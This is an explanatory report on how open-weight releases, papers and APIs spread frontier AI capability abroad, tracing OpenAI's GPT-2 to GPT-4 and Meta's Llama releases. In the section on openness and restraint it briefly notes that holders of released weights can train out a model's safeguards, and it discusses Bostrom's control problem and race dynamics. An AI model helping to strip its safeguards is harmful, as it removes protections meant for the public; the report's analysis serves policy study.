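# What openly released AI models and papers tell foreign developers about how frontier models work

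## What each form of release discloses

A small number of companies train frontier AI models, the most capable general-purpose AI systems of their time. They include OpenAI and Anthropic in the United States and DeepSeek and Moonshot AI in China. Some let anyone download the finished model, others sell access and keep the rest secret, and a few have moved from one practice to the other. Depending on the release, a developer in another country may get a working model, learn how the model is built, learn how to train one like it, or learn only that someone has trained one. In public debate, people use the word "open" for all of these, which makes it hard to say who learned what from whom.

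### How a language model is made

A language model predicts what comes next in a text. Its developer begins with a tokenizer, which consists of a fixed list of words and pieces of words (tokens) and a rule for cutting text into them. Each token has a number, so a sentence becomes a sequence of numbers.

The developer then settles the architecture, the design of the network that will process those numbers. Most leading models use the transformer, a design whose "attention" mechanism lets the model draw on the most relevant parts of the text before it, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the work of more than 100 experts, explains. A transformer turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers whose length is the model's hidden dimension, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer multiplies them by large tables of numbers, or matrices. The entries in those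 matrices are the weights. With a hidden dimension of 4,096, a single square matrix holds 4,096 × 4,096 weights, about 16.8 million, and a model contains many matrices. At the end of the stack the model gives every token on its list a raw score, the logit *z*, and a standard formula turns the logits into probabilities:

*p(token i) = exp(z_i) / Σ_j exp(z_j)*

The weights start as random numbers. In pretraining, the developer runs a very large collection of text through the model and computes, at each position, the loss −log *p*(actual next token), which is small where the model gave the right token a high probability. An algorithm then adjusts every weight slightly to lower the loss, and repeats this over the whole collection. Pretraining a leading model takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. The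 product is a base model, which continues text fluently but makes a poor assistant.

Post-training turns the base model into something people can use. The developer trains it further on chosen examples (supervised fine-tuning) and then by reinforcement learning, which rewards good answers and penalises bad ones. The rewards may follow human preferences or, in mathematics and programming, an automatic check of whether the answer is correct. During 2025, capability gains came increasingly from post-training and from extra computing when the model is used, whereas earlier gains had come mostly from bigger models and more data. This shift affects what anyone can learn from a release. Post-training changes the weights but usually leaves the architecture alone, so two models with the same number of layers and the same width can differ greatly in what they can do.

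A model's capability is what it can do, and outsiders gain that capability once they can run the model. Its design is its tokenizer and architecture. Its training recipe is the data mixture, methods, settings and order of steps that produced its weights.

### The forms of release

Open source in the strict sense discloses the most. The Open Source Initiative, the non-profit that maintains the standard definition of open-source software, published a definition for AI in 2024. It requires that anyone be free to use, study, modify and share the system. To make this possible, the developer must release the weights, the complete code for processing the data and for training and running the model, and "data information" detailed enough for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system. Data information covers where the data came from, how the developer selected, labelled and filtered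 them, and where to get any that are public or for sale. The developer does not have to release data that it cannot share.

The security technologist Bruce Schneier criticized the exception in *AI Industry is Trying to Subvert the Definition of "Open Source AI"* (Schneier, 2024). He argued that training data is the source code of a neural network, since it is how the model gets programmed, and that a definition that lets developers withhold any of it makes no sense. In the notes to *The Open Source AI Definition 1.0*, the Open Source Initiative counters that practitioners do not necessarily go back to the training data when they modify a trained model. The two arguments concern different tasks. A company adapting an existing model starts from the weights and can manage without the original data, but one training a comparable model from scratch needs that data or an equal substitute, so Schneier's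 comparison fits its situation better.

Few developers release as much as the definition requires. One that does is the Allen Institute for AI, a US research non-profit, which releases data and code with its models. Its paper *Olmo 3* (2025) reports that its 32-billion-parameter base model outperforms the other fully open models, with double-digit leads in mathematics and code over those of the same size. In the same comparison, the model scores a few points below strong open-weight models. At the end of 2025, a foreign developer could therefore have a complete recipe, but the model it produces is somewhat weaker than the best downloadable ones.

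An open-weight release usually consists of the weights and enough code to run them. Outsiders can use the model's capabilities on their own machines for as long as they like. They also necessarily learn its design, because the number and shapes of the matrices give the number of layers, the hidden dimension and the size of the token list, and nobody could run the model without knowing how the parts connect. They learn much less about how the model was trained. The Open Source Initiative's comparison of open weights with open-source AI lists the training code, the dataset and the intermediate checkpoints (copies of the weights saved during training) as typically missing, and the composition of the data as partly or wholly undisclosed. Because the weights are only the end result of training, an outsider can establish that a model is good at mathematics without being able to tell which data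 or rewards made it so.

A detailed paper can explain why the developer chose a design and which methods worked, and in what order, but someone still has to pay for training before there is a model to run. Papers often leave out details about training data. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes disclosure about this data as limited and inconsistent across the industry, and accepts that trade secrets sometimes justify withholding it.

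With API access, outsiders send text to a model running on the developer's machines and receive its answers. The developer can monitor use, turn customers away, and change or withdraw the model at any time. The model's design and training recipe stay hidden, apart from what outsiders can work out from prices, speeds and raw outputs. But outsiders can use the answers to train another model, a technique known as distillation.

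A bare announcement, such as a press release or a set of test scores, shows only that a result is possible, but even that is useful. A research director who does not know whether an approach can work has to weigh the cost of trying it against the chance of total failure, and a rival's demonstrated success removes much of that doubt.

| Form of release | Capability | Design | Training recipe | Training data |
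|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full open source | Yes, to keep | Yes | Yes, with code | Full description; the data themselves where the developer can share them |
| Open weights | Yes, to keep | Yes | Little, unless a paper comes with them | Usually not |
| Detailed paper | No; the reader must rebuild it | Mostly | In part | A description at best |
| API access | On loan | No, beyond what outsiders can infer | No | No |
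| Bare announcement | No | No | No | No |

Every form of release in the table shows that the capability can be achieved. The rows are only roughly ordered, since a rival can sometimes learn more about training from a thorough paper without weights than from weights without a paper, and many releases combine the two. Nick Bostrom, in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), described openness as having several dimensions, each a matter of degree, which fits the table better than a single scale from closed to open.

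### What an outsider needs besides disclosure

Most of the world's companies could not use even a complete recipe for a leading model. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* estimates that building one from scratch costs hundreds of millions of US dollars. The money goes on chips, data and people, all of which are scarce. Running the largest finished models is also expensive. A model with one trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, fills a terabyte of memory, so a company needs at least thirteen chips with 80 gigabytes each just to hold it. *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (Basdevant, François and colleagues, 2024), which reports on a meeting of researchers and companies mostly sympathetic to openness, acknowledges that adapting large models takes substantial investment in hardware, so openness by itself may leave influence with the well-resourced laboratories.

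The value of know-how is harder to estimate. A paper seldom records the settings that failed or what the engineers did when a training run went wrong. People carry that knowledge with them, and Bostrom counted the movement of staff and interns between companies as an important route by which ideas spread. He also drew on the concept of "absorptive capacity" from the economics of innovation, which holds that firms do original research partly to stay good enough to understand and use what others publish. Copying takes time and effort, so the originator keeps a lead for a while even when anyone may use the idea.

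A company that reaches a result after a rival has published it may have been about to reach it anyway. *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) uses the term "counterfactual possession" for whether somebody would have obtained the knowledge without the publication. Release dates alone cannot settle this. Evidence that a foreign developer used a release, such as reused weights, a copied architecture or an acknowledgement in a paper, is much stronger.

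### Why nobody can recall released weights

Weights are files that anyone can copy exactly once they are on a public server. A developer can delete its own page, but not the copies other people have made. *Beyond the Binary* (Bengüsu Özcan, Alex Petropoulos and Max Reddel, 2025), a report from the Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank, says that such models come with "no undo button". Licence terms can forbid certain uses, but Özcan and colleagues consider their enforcement weak, so they see technical access to the weights as a more pressing concern than the legal conditions attached to them.

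When a company finds a fault in a model behind an API, it repairs the model once and every customer gets the repair. With open weights, the developer can only publish a new version and hope that people adopt it. In *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, Brian Tse, Oskar Galeev and colleagues (2026) write that a developer can release a closed model's weights at any later date but can never take them back. Concordia AI, a social enterprise working on AI safety, wrote the framework with Z.AI, a Chinese company that releases open-weight models itself, so it is not the work of opponents of open release.

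Neither a published paper nor a released model can be recalled. A reader of the paper has to assemble staff, data and chips before using what it describes, while someone who downloads the model and has adequate hardware gets its full capability the same day. However, the downloaded model does not improve, so it loses value relative to newer models over time.

### What Bostrom and Shevlane and Dafoe predict

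Bostrom's paper is about the long run, when AI systems reach or exceed general human ability. He judges openness by how it affects the control problem (how to make such a system do what its designers intend) and the political problem (how to ensure that whoever commands it uses it for the common good). By openness he mostly means the prompt release of source code and free publication of algorithms and insights. In the short run, he expected more openness to spread existing techniques only a little faster, because so much was already public in 2017. In the medium term, he found the effect on progress unclear. Firms that cannot profit from secrecy may invest less in research, though some incentives to publish remain, such as attracting talented researchers, who prefer employers that let them build a reputation.

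Bostrom's main argument is that sharing algorithms tightens the race between developers. If every developer has the same algorithms, they differ only in computing power and data, so more of them end up close to the front, and the leader cannot pause without risking its lead. Bostrom imagines a control mechanism that takes six months to build after the rest of the system is finished. In a tight race, a team that spends those six months may lose its lead to a less careful one, and a larger field is more likely to include such a team. The same problem arises with a safety measure that slows the system down, in his example by a factor of a hundred.

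He also saw real benefits in openness. A tighter race makes it less likely that one small group will monopolise advanced AI. Outsiders who can examine a system may also improve its safety more than its performance, because developers get plenty of objective feedback about performance but can more easily deceive themselves about safety. He welcomed openness about safety methods and goals almost without reservation, but was much warier of openness about science and code near the end of the race. Being open early and secretive later would capture some of the benefit with fewer of the drawbacks. But a developer that keeps the option of closing cannot credibly promise to share, and that promise was one of the main attractions of openness.

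Bostrom lists source code, science, data, safety techniques, capabilities and goals as kinds of openness, but not trained weights. The omission affects his forecast, because he expected shared algorithms to make computing power the main advantage. Anyone who downloads a model's weights benefits from the computing power another company used to train it, without having to match it. They still face the full disadvantage of having less computing power when they try to train the next model.

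Shevlane and Dafoe asked whether publishing AI research helps those who would misuse it more than those who would prevent the misuse. They wrote after OpenAI delayed the release of its GPT-2 language model in 2019, when both sides in the dispute over the delay were borrowing arguments from computer security. In their framework, how much a potential attacker gains from publication depends on whether they would have obtained the knowledge anyway and how well they can absorb and apply it. How much defenders gain depends on the same factors, and also on whether a defence exists and how easily it spreads.

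Shevlane and Dafoe describe a "Goldilocks zone" of attackers who gain most from published knowledge because they are capable enough to use it but not to have found it alone. They draw the zone as a curve, which can be illustrated with invented numbers. A group's score is the chance that it can apply the knowledge multiplied by the chance that it would not have had it anyway. A weak group that could almost never apply the knowledge scores 0.1 × 1.0 = 0.1. A world-class laboratory scores 1.0 × 0.1 = 0.1, because it would soon have made the discovery itself. A middling group might score 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56.

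Who benefits most from a release depends on the kind of knowledge it discloses. Deep scientific insight helps groups just below the top, who can use it immediately and might never have reached it themselves. Code helps less skilled groups, since strong ones can reconstruct it from the paper. Weights help groups that can't afford training. Shevlane and Dafoe had malicious users in mind, but the same reasoning applies to rival companies. It implies that released weights should spread capability widely, to firms that could never have trained the model, while published methods should matter most to a few strong laboratories that already have the chips and staff.

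Shevlane and Dafoe concluded that AI misuse is harder to fix than a software flaw. A programmer can often repair a software flaw within weeks and distribute the repair automatically, but AI misuse tends to exploit social habits. Criminals had already faked the voice of a company's chief executive over the telephone, and nobody can issue a patch for the habit of trusting a familiar voice. Shevlane and Dafoe therefore argued, tentatively, that publication would, on balance, harm security in a significant fraction of cases. They also rejected the excuse that somebody else will publish soon, arguing that researchers should ask which decision they would want the whole field to adopt. Their framework deliberately leaves out economic growth, scientific progress and the other benefits of publishing, so a negative result on security is only one input to a decision about release.

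### Openness and restraint

Much of the case for openness rests on outside scrutiny. Researchers can audit open weights for faults and compare a developer's claims with the model's behaviour. Tse and colleagues point out that some research on models' inner mechanisms, and some on keeping models under control, requires the weights. But it follows from the table that an auditor without the training code or the checkpoints may find a bias and be unable to tell when or how it entered the model. The Open Source Initiative raises this objection to weights-only releases.

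Competition and access matter at least as much to countries without a leading laboratory. A firm that can build on downloaded weights avoids most of the cost of pretraining and does not need a foreign supplier's permission. A hospital can keep patient data on site. Speakers of languages that large companies neglect can adapt a model for themselves. Tse and colleagues list all these benefits and accept that the benefits of an open release may outweigh the added risk.

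The first reason for restraint is that developers cannot take back released weights, so they lose control of the model. Anyone with the weights can train out the safeguards and share the altered copy without the developer knowing. Users can also weaken safeguards by accident when they fine-tune on harmless data. According to Tse and colleagues, the largest models are expensive enough to run and alter that deliberate misuse is mainly limited to well-resourced groups. This somewhat eases the concern about lone criminals, but not about states.

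Technical work may ease the conflict. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) cites a 2025 experiment in which developers filtered text about biological hazards out of the pretraining data. The resulting model was more than ten times as resistant to later attempts to teach it that material as models with safeguards added in post-training. Such filtering preserves most of a model's usefulness to outsiders, but it does not reduce competitive pressure.

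The sources disagree about that pressure. Bostrom's most serious worry was that openness would make the race closer and leave no time to solve the control problem. Tse and colleagues leave loss of control out of their list of risks because, they say, no substantial evidence shows that open weights make it worse than closed release does. But their framework compares ways of releasing a given model, while Bostrom was concerned with the whole field of competitors, so the lack of evidence they cite does not answer his worry.

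The open-weight lag is the time a downloadable model takes to match a closed one. Özcan and colleagues cite a 2024 estimate by the research organisation Epoch AI of 5 to 22 months, depending on the task, and *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* puts it at only several months. A shorter lag gives defenders less time to prepare for a capability before anyone can download it, and leaves a leading developer less time for the six-month pause in Bostrom's example.

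## OpenAI from GPT-2 to GPT-4

OpenAI published the full weights of GPT-2 in 2019. In 2020 it described GPT-3 in detail but did not release the weights, and in 2023 it released GPT-4 with a report that leaves out even the model's size. Because OpenAI disclosed less each time, comparing the three releases gives a rough test of how much foreign developers depended on its disclosures.

### GPT-2's staged release

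On 14 February 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model trained on 40 gigabytes of web text that could write a fairly convincing news story from an invented headline. The accompanying paper described four versions, the largest with 48 layers and a hidden dimension of 1,600. OpenAI published the weights of the smallest version but withheld the larger versions and the training data, citing concerns about malicious use such as fake news and spam.

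The paper disclosed the model's design all the same. In a standard transformer layer, attention uses four matrices of size *d* × *d*, where *d* is the hidden dimension, and the rest of the layer uses two of size *d* × 4*d*. A layer therefore holds about 12*d*² weights, and a model with *L* layers has a total size of roughly

*N ≈ 12 L d²*

For the largest GPT-2, this gives 12 × 48 × 1,600², or 1.47 billion parameters. The model has 1.5 billion, and most of the rest are in the table that turns tokens into vectors.

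Researchers immediately disagreed about the danger. Jeremy Howard, a machine-learning researcher, warned that such systems could fill email and the web with plausible prose and drown out everyone else. Anima Anandkumar, who directed machine-learning research at the chip company Nvidia, saw no evidence that GPT-2 could do the harm OpenAI described and called the decision the "opposite of open".

OpenAI then released the model in stages: 124 million parameters in February, 355 million in May, 774 million in August and the full 1.5 billion in November. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019), OpenAI's report on the staged release, explains that the gaps between releases left time to analyse risks and benefits as model size increased.

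Other groups caught up during those gaps. By August, OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, and Nvidia had trained a GPT-2 model with 8.3 billion parameters. Several developers followed OpenAI's example, including AI21 Labs, an Israeli start-up that published only a 345-million-parameter version of its text generator. But in the same month, a replication called OpenGPT-2, which had cost about $50,000 in rented computing, appeared online with a reconstruction of the training data. Outsiders could download this substitute for the withheld model six months after the announcement and more than two months before OpenAI released the original.

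OpenAI's evidence from that summer included a Cornell University study in which 72% of one group of readers judged GPT-2's articles credible, compared with 83% for real articles from the *New York Times*, although a person had picked out the better GPT-2 samples. OpenAI said such results made it more cautious about releasing language models, and that misuse of the 774-million-parameter version could still change its plans.

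OpenAI released the full model on 5 November, according to the technology news site Synced (2019). OpenAI explained that this last step added little risk because readers had given text from the largest model a credibility score of 6.91 out of 10, against 6.72 for the version already public. It also said it had "seen no strong evidence of misuse so far". However, extremism researchers at the Middlebury Institute had shown that groups could fine-tune GPT-2 to write propaganda for four ideologies, and OpenAI's detector caught only about 95% of the model's output. A detector that is right 95% of the time on both human and machine text would still raise mostly false alarms if one message in a hundred were machine-written. Among a million messages, it would flag 9,500 machine-written ones and 49,500 human ones.

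The lack of observed misuse is weak evidence that the early caution was unnecessary. For most of the nine months, people who might have misused the model had only the smaller versions, and OpenAI admitted that it could not know of every threat. It also acknowledged that motivated groups could replicate a model even if its weights were not released.

### GPT-3: a detailed paper without weights

In May 2020 OpenAI published its paper on GPT-3, a model with 175 billion parameters. Given a few worked examples in its input, GPT-3 could often do a new task without further training, an ability called few-shot learning. The paper listed its 96 layers, its hidden dimension of 12,288, the settings used in training, the sources of the data and the method of filtering them. A competent reader could also work out the computing effort. Training takes about six operations per parameter per token, two to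 compute the prediction and four to compute the adjustments, which gives the rule

*C ≈ 6 N D*

where *D* is the number of training tokens. For GPT-3 this is 6 × 175 billion × 300 billion, or about 3.15 × 10²³ FLOP.

OpenAI never released GPT-3's weights. From June 2020 it sold access through an API instead. OpenAI said that the income would pay for research, that few outsiders could run such a large model anyway, and that an API would let it cut off customers who misused the model.

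According to *Artefacts of Intelligence*, Shevlane's doctoral thesis on how AI researchers share their work, OpenAI published the paper but kept the weights because it assumed the computing cost would make the trained model the hardest part for bad actors to recreate. Some researchers worried about risk thought the paper was more dangerous, since it showed the whole field that a very large model trained on a lot of data gains impressive abilities. A senior member of OpenAI told Shevlane that the company had held the paper back for months, and that the wait was nerve-racking because a rival might publish first. Competition therefore still gave OpenAI a reason to publish in 2020.

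### Who built comparable models

Chinese researchers moved first, with a small model. A group from Tsinghua University and the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence released a 2.6-billion-parameter Chinese model about six months after GPT-3, according to *GPT-3 is No Longer the Only Game in Town*, an article in the newsletter Last Week in AI. Much larger models followed from 2021. The most careful record of them is *Understanding the diffusion of large language models*, Ben Cottier's 2022 report for the research organisation Rethink Priorities. The table lists the main models from outside the United States, with Cottier's estimates of when training ended and how each compared with GPT-3.

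| Model | Developer and country | Training ended (months after GPT-3 paper) | Made public | Compared with GPT-3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PanGu-α, 200 billion | Huawei, Peng Cheng Laboratory and partners, China | October 2020 (5) | April 2021 | Worse |
| Gopher, 280 billion | DeepMind, United Kingdom | December 2020 (7) | December 2021 | Better |
| HyperCLOVA, 204 billion | Naver, South Korea | May 2021 (12) | May 2021 | Possibly similar |
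| Jurassic-1 Jumbo, 178 billion | AI21 Labs, Israel | June 2021 (13) | August 2021 | Similar |
| Yuan 1.0, 245 billion | Inspur, China | July 2021 (14) | October 2021 | Probably similar, in Chinese |
| ERNIE 3.0 Titan, 260 billion | Baidu, China | September 2021 (16) | December 2021 | Probably similar, in Chinese |
| BLOOM, 176 billion | BigScience, international, with French public funding | July 2022 (26) | July 2022 | Similar |
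| GLM-130B | Tsinghua University and Zhipu AI, China | August 2022 (27) | August 2022 | Probably better |

The papers on the Chinese and Korean models show what their developers took from OpenAI. In *PanGu-α*, Zeng, Ren and colleagues (2021) explained that they built a Chinese model because GPT-3 was available only through a limited API and had been trained mainly on English. They used the same general type of transformer as GPT-3, with an extra layer of their own on top. They also followed GPT-3's published method of selecting training text, in which a classifier is trained to score each document and those with low scores are discarded. But they trained the model on 2,048 of Huawei's Ascend processors, using Huawei's software, and cut about 80 terabytes of raw data down to 1.1 terabytes of Chinese text.

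Naver, which runs South Korea's leading search engine, followed GPT-3 more closely. In *What Changes Can Large-scale Language Models Bring*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2021) state that HyperCLOVA has the same architecture as GPT-3 and that they chose its model sizes by interpolating between OpenAI's. At each size close to one of OpenAI's, the learning rate (which controls how far each training step moves the weights) matches the GPT-3 paper's. The training code came from Megatron-LM, which Nvidia had released publicly.

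Naver adapted the published GPT-3 recipe to Korean. By character count, less than 0.02% of GPT-3's training data was Korean, so the model's weights would have been a poor starting point and less useful to Naver than the recipe. Nearly half of HyperCLOVA's 562 billion tokens of training data came from blogs, and much of the rest came from other Korean websites. GPT-3's tokenizer starts from bytes, and each Korean character takes up three bytes, so Kim and colleagues first split the text into meaningful units such as nouns and particles.

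A developer could follow GPT-3's recipe within a year and still not have an equal model, so claims that these models matched GPT-3 need some care. PanGu-α's largest version was trained on only about 40 billion tokens. By the rule above, that took 6 × 207 billion × 40 billion, or about 5 × 10²² FLOP, a sixth of GPT-3's total. Zeng and colleagues ran their few-shot tests only on the versions with 2.6 and 13 billion parameters. Kim and colleagues documented models up to 82 billion parameters, leaving out the 204-billion-parameter model that Naver had announced. Given 70 examples, the 82-billion-parameter model classified the sentiment of film reviews correctly 88.2% of the time, slightly below a much smaller model trained for the task. It was poor at translating Korean into English, scoring 10.4 on a standard scale where a specialised system scored 40.3.

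### Cottier's study of how GPT-3 spread

Cottier examined nine models in depth, including GPT-3, and others more briefly. He called a model "GPT-3-like" if it predicts text, uses all its parameters for every token and took at least 10²³ FLOP to train. PanGu-α falls below that threshold. The project took about 500 hours, and he interviewed or corresponded with around 30 experts, about 17 of whom had worked on large language models.

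The length of the lag depends on which achievement is measured. DeepMind had a better model after seven months, though it published nothing about it for another year. Meta announced the first successful replication, OPT-175B, in May 2022, after 23 months. Cottier counted it as a replication because its accuracy was within about 2% of GPT-3's across 14 tests. Researchers could apply for its weights, and he estimated that hundreds to thousands could qualify. As of mid-November 2022, two and a half years after the GPT-3 paper, he was 90% confident that no clearly better model was available for anyone to download.

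Cottier distinguished four ways in which a model or the knowledge behind it can spread:

- In open publication, the developer makes the weights, code or method public.
- In replication, another developer trains the same design from scratch and gets nearly the same performance.
- In incremental research, a developer changes an existing method slightly and gets a comparable or better model.
- In multiple discovery, two groups reach the same idea independently.

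Until OPT-175B, GPT-3-like models spread mostly through incremental research. Naver, for example, built HyperCLOVA by adapting GPT-3's method to Korean rather than trying to reproduce GPT-3 itself. Independent discovery played little part in his account. He estimated that without OpenAI's papers, someone else would have taken another six months (90% range: 1 to 18 months) to discover either GPT-3's abilities or the scaling laws behind them. Those laws relate a model's performance to its size and to the amount of data and computation used to train it.

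He ranked computing power as the largest obstacle, followed by expertise. By his estimate, OpenAI's final training run for GPT-3 cost about $12 million, and experiments and failed attempts raised the total to about $49 million. Meta's final run two years later cost about $1.7 million, largely because newer chips did more work for the same price. Money and skill could partly replace each other. Only three to seven laboratories could have matched GPT-3 by May 2022 with a total computing budget of about $2 million. With $10 million, four people with two years' combined experience might have managed it. He was 85% confident that every publicly known model of this class came from a company with more than $10 million in capital, or from a partnership with one.

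Technical disclosure saved other developers only a little. Cottier estimated that publishing all the training settings saves about 8% of the computing cost of a replication. If OpenAI had released its training code, it would have saved EleutherAI, a volunteer group trying to replicate GPT-3, about two months, but Meta only two weeks. EleutherAI did use GPT-3's published settings, because it could not afford to search for its own. A cloud company gave it free computing power, but its model still reached only 20 billion parameters.

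Cottier ranked publicity about GPT-3's abilities first among the things that sped others up, ahead of donated computing power and free training software. The leading laboratories already had chips, data and engineers, but in his view they lacked the insight that scaling up language models would pay off so well. GPT-3 gave them an existence proof, and excitement about it rose most sharply when people began posting what they had done with the API, rather than when the paper came out. His best guess is that knowledge of GPT-3 brought forward the work of DeepMind and Google by six months. The testimony behind this is weaker than the ranking suggests. Geoffrey Irving, a senior author of the Gopher paper, told him that DeepMind had begun to scale up its models before GPT-3, and that GPT-3 added "an organizational push".

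The figures are one analyst's estimates, and many have ranges that span a factor of ten. Cottier also wanted to slow the spread of advanced AI and recommended that developers disclose less, so readers have reason not to treat his work as a neutral assessment of openness. He warns on his database's cover sheet that the data are incomplete and the sources are not always the most reliable. When readers later questioned whether OPT-175B was a real replication, Cottier accepted that he should have flagged the doubt and had missed some important late evidence. If OPT-175B was not a real replication, the true lag was longer than 23 months. His finding that computing power mattered more than publication seems more reliable, because it also explains why rich companies in several countries succeeded while volunteers with the same papers did not.

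### What OpenAI withheld about GPT-4

In late 2022, Cottier put a 70% probability on the top three developers becoming more closed. OpenAI released GPT-4 on 14 March 2023. Its technical report, about a hundred pages long, describes a transformer that OpenAI trained to predict the next token on public and licensed data and then improved with human feedback. The report omits details of the architecture, model size, hardware, training compute, dataset construction and training method. Without the number of layers, the width or the number of tokens, outsiders could not apply either of the formulas above and had to rely on unofficial accounts.

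The report did contain one technical result useful to rivals. OpenAI had predicted GPT-4's final loss from training runs that used at most a ten-thousandth of the compute. A company deciding whether to spend a hundred million dollars on a training run could conclude that the outcome would be reasonably predictable. This result and the published test scores gave rivals the same kind of insight that Cottier thought had prompted DeepMind and Google to act in 2020.

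The report attributes the silence to "the competitive landscape and the safety implications" of such models. Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, expanded on both reasons in an interview with The Verge the next day. He said that GPT-4 had taken nearly the whole company a long time to build, and that many others wanted to do the same. He called safety a less pressing reason than competition for now, but expected this to change as models became able to cause great harm. He also said that OpenAI had been wrong to share its research so openly in its early years. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, had admitted the same in an essay that February, writing that the company now aimed to share access to its systems and their benefits safely.

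### Competition or safety?

The GPT-2 episode fits the safety explanation well. OpenAI set up a for-profit arm in March 2019. *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (Stoltz, Taylor and Kumar, 2026) describes it as one of several subsidiaries that let OpenAI take investment. Microsoft invested a billion dollars in July. OpenAI still released the full model in November, after it had found little misuse and others had published similar systems. However, it had no GPT-2 business to protect.

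Safety becomes a weaker explanation over time for why OpenAI withheld GPT-3's weights. By the summer of 2022, outsiders could obtain OPT-175B and BLOOM, so releasing the original GPT-3 would have added little to what a misuser could get. Similar circumstances had helped to justify the full release of GPT-2, but OpenAI kept GPT-3's weights, and by then it was selling access to the model.

By 2023 OpenAI was withholding technical details, such as the number of layers in a model, that it had freely published three years earlier. Competition seems a better explanation than concern about misuse, because these details are useful to a rival developer but not to a spammer. The commercial stakes had also grown much larger. ChatGPT became a mass-market product within weeks of its launch in November 2022, Microsoft committed billions more to OpenAI in January 2023, and Google announced a competing chatbot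 in February.

The safety case is stronger if the danger is a closer race between developers that leaves less time for safety work, which Bostrom feared most. OpenAI asked expert forecasters how launching GPT-4 might speed up the race. They predicted that waiting another six months and launching with less publicity would slow it down. OpenAI had already spent more than six months testing the model, but it did not wait another six.

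GPT-4 was more capable and more valuable than its predecessors, so concern about either safety or competition could explain why OpenAI became more secretive in 2023. What the company withheld suggests that competition mattered more. Sutskever also ranked competition above safety, even though safety was the more flattering reason to give. OpenAI may have had a legal motive too. Copyright disputes over training data had begun by then, and a list of sources would have helped potential plaintiffs. Sutskever told The Verge that the company regarded training data as technology and kept it secret for much the same reason as the number of parameters.

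In 2024, OpenAI hid most of its o1 model's reasoning from users, but in 2025 it returned to publishing weights with a model family called gpt-oss.

Critics of the GPT-4 report objected mainly to the loss of scientific scrutiny. Ben Schmidt of the AI company Nomic argued that people cannot decide where a model is unsafe to use without knowing what data shaped its biases. Sasha Luccioni, a researcher at Hugging Face, told *Nature* that closed models are dead ends for science. Meta had raised the complaint before GPT-4, when it justified releasing OPT-175B by saying that restricted access kept researchers from studying how large models work and why they fail. Stoltz and colleagues advise social scientists to start with small open models so that others can replicate their findings.

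The secrecy also made GPT-4's test scores harder to interpret. Soon after the release, a programmer found that it solved all ten easy pre-2021 problems from a coding competition site but none of ten recent ones. The older problems were probably in GPT-4's training data, but only someone with access to that data could check.

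## Meta's Llama models

Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, moved towards releasing its models openly at about the time OpenAI stopped describing its own. Between February 2023 and April 2025, Meta published four generations of its Llama language models, and in April 2026 it replaced them with a closed model. In those years, Chinese developers both imitated Llama's design and adapted the finished models.

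### From restricted research model to free download

Meta announced the first Llama on 24 February 2023, less than three weeks before GPT-4. It came in four sizes, from 7 to 65 billion parameters. The accompanying paper described the architecture and named the sources of the training data, including Wikipedia, code from GitHub and a book collection called Books3. Meta gave the weights only to researchers who applied for them, and only for non-commercial use.

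The restriction lasted a week, until 3 March, when someone posted a link on the message board 4chan that let anyone download the weights. Meta asked Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models, to remove copies, and later asked GitHub to take down a script that downloaded the weights. Both sites complied, but the files had already spread.

Meta reported that the 13-billion-parameter version beat the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 on most tests. At two bytes per parameter, the smaller model takes up 26 gigabytes, compared with 350 for GPT-3, so a single high-end chip could run it. Less than four months earlier, Cottier had been 90% confident that nobody could download a model clearly better than GPT-3. Training the largest Llama had taken 6 × 65 billion × 1.4 trillion, or about 5.5 × 10²³ FLOP, by the rule *C ≈ 6ND*, and anyone who found the link could download the trained model for free.

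In April 2023 the US company Together AI used the paper's list of data sources to start rebuilding Llama's training data in a public project called RedPajama, which began with about 1.2 trillion tokens. By then, Stanford researchers had turned the smallest Llama model into an assistant called Alpaca at modest cost.

Llama 2 followed on 18 July 2023. This time anyone who accepted the licence could download the weights and use them commercially, although companies with more than 700 million users needed separate permission. The licence also forbade using Llama 2 or its outputs to improve any other language model. Meta disclosed less about the training data than before, saying little more than that the text was a new mix from public sources and excluded data from Meta's own products. One plausible reason is that authors including the comedian Sarah Silverman had sued the company earlier that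 month over copyrighted books in its training data.

| Model | Date | Largest version released | Training tokens | Who could get the weights | What Meta disclosed about the data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1 | February 2023 | 65 billion | 1.4 trillion | Approved researchers, then anyone after the leak | Named sources |
| Llama 2 | July 2023 | 70 billion | 2 trillion | Anyone accepting the licence | Almost nothing |
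| Llama 3.1 | July 2024 | 405 billion | 15.6 trillion | Anyone accepting the licence | Proportions and filtering, but no list of sources |
| Llama 4 | April 2025 | 400 billion, 17 billion active per token | About 22 trillion | Anyone accepting the licence | General categories |

Meta released Llama 3 in two smaller sizes in April 2024 and added a 405-billion-parameter version under the name Llama 3.1 on 23 July. The new licence dropped the ban on training other models with Llama's outputs, which allowed foreign companies to distil Meta's largest model.

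### What the Llama 3 paper disclosed

Meta released its 405-billion-parameter model with a long paper, *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024). The paper describes the design only briefly. The model has 126 layers, a hidden dimension of 16,384 and a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, all of which anyone could have read off the weights. The formula used above for GPT-2 gives 12 × 126 × 16,384², or about 406 billion parameters, although Llama divides the weights within each layer differently. Most of the paper covers things that can't be learned from the weights.

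About half of the training tokens carried general knowledge, a quarter were mathematics and reasoning, 17% were code and 8% were in languages other than English. To choose this mix, Meta's researchers trained several small models on each candidate mix and used the results to predict how a large model would perform. They also used Llama 2 to label sample web pages by whether they met a written standard of quality, then trained a smaller, faster classifier on those labels to score the whole collection. Deleting every line that occurred more than six times in a block of 30 million documents removed some good text along with the menus and cookie warnings, but still improved the model. Meta did not name its sources this time, so nobody could rebuild the dataset as Together AI had rebuilt the first Llama's.

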